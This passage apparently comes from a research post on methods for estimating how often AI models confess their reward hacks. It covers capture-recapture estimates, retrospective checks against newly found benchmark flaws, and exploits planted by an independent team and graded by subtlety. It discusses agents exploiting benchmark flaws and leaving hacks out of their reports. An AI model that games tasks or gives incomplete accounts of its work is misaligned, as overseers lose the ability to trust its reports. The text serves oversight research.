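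For reward hacks, recall estimates probably tend to be too high, because blatant hacks are likely to be the easiest both to report and to detect. A monitor that reads the chain of thought adds another correlation between detection and self-reporting, because a model that describes its hack openly while working may also be more likely to report it afterward. Researchers could reduce that correlation by giving the monitor only the actions and files. If models instead mostly reported hacks that left few traces, the overlap between reported and detected hacks would be too small, making the estimated total too high and the estimated recall too low.

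No published study seems to have used a model's confessions as one of the two samples. AISI's data would suit such a study if the institute also asked the model for reports on runs that its monitor had not flagged. Without those reports, researchers would have no confessions to hacks that the monitor missed, so they could not estimate the total.

### Checking old confessions against newly found flaws

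Developers sometimes discover a flaw long after models have begun to use it. Users of SWE-bench Verified found that agents could look ahead in a project's recorded history to see how programmers had fixed the bug the agents were assigned. Outsiders could use the benchmark's public records to check how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI searched its own records and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes in some runs, though never the official fix for the bug it was working on.

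Researchers could do the same with confessions. A developer would save the confession from every run. When someone discovered a new flaw, the developer would search the old runs for those that exploited it and count how many of their confessions mentioned it. The search may be as simple as looking for a certain command. This would give the developer a record of hacks that nobody planted, almost as clear as the record from a planted exploit.

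Suppose 40 old runs used the flaw and 12 of the confessions mentioned it, giving a recall of 30%. If the same model had admitted 90% of its planted hacks, the gap would be strong evidence that planted hacks make self-reports look too complete. Nobody knew about the flaw at the time, so neither the request for a confession nor the judge that graded it could have been designed around the flaw.

How the flaw was discovered affects the result. If a confession led to the discovery, at least one of the old confessions must mention the flaw. Flaws that no confession mentioned may still be undiscovered, so the average recall over known flaws would be too high. Leaving out every flaw discovered through a confession would make the average too low, because it would remove the cases where confessions worked. The developer should report recall with and without those flaws. Comparing the two figures would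 show how much the route of discovery matters, but neither would cover flaws that nobody finds.

The 40 runs also provide less evidence than 40 separate hacks would, because they all exploit the same flaw. A model that treats searching a project's history as normal research may leave it out of its report every time.

A developer that didn't ask for confessions at the time could still request them if it had kept the model and the full conversations. The request would have to avoid mentioning the flaw. Many evaluators already store ordinary final reports, so researchers could check these for unprompted disclosures right away.

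CAISI's search and the leaderboard checks covered what agents did rather than what they reported. Nobody seems to have published a similar retrospective check of confessions.

### Exploits planted by a separate team

Waiting for new flaws could take years. Planting exploits again would be faster, and it would avoid some of the problems with error seeding if a separate team did the planting. That team would have no part in confession training or in writing the request, and it would keep the list of exploits secret until all the confessions were graded. The developer then couldn't train the model on similar cases or word its request to fit them.

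The team would also vary how subtle the exploits are. It could measure this by how many steps a hack takes, whether the instructions clearly forbid it, and how many independent reviewers notice it in a transcript. The researchers would report recall for each level rather than a single average. An invented example shows why:

| Type of exploit | Recall | Share of planted hacks | Share of natural hacks |
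|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Moderate | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Subtle | 20% | 10% | 50% |

Average recall on the planted hacks is 74%, but it drops to 46% when weighted by the mix of natural hacks. Even 46% could be too high, because researchers would have to estimate the natural mix from the hacks they had found, and subtle hacks would be missing from those too.

The trend in recall across levels of subtlety may be more useful than either average. If recall stays near 90% from the most obvious exploits to the most subtle, the mix of natural hacks hardly matters, and the planted result is a more credible guide to ordinary use. If recall falls steeply, as in the table, a developer has good reason to expect low recall on subtle natural hacks, even without knowing how common they are. This comparison requires enough hacks at each level.

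Comparing lists from two teams would give some idea of how many types of exploit neither has thought of. If each team independently devised 20 types and 16 were on both lists, capture-recapture would suggest about 25 types in all, of which the teams had covered 24. If only 5 were on both lists, the estimate would be 80, of which the teams had covered 35. Both teams would probably think of the obvious types, so the true number could be higher in either case.

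Nobody seems to have tried this design on confessions either, although much of the software exists. An outside team could supply the list of hacks for Roth and colleagues' wrapper, but gradual exploits would be hard to include.
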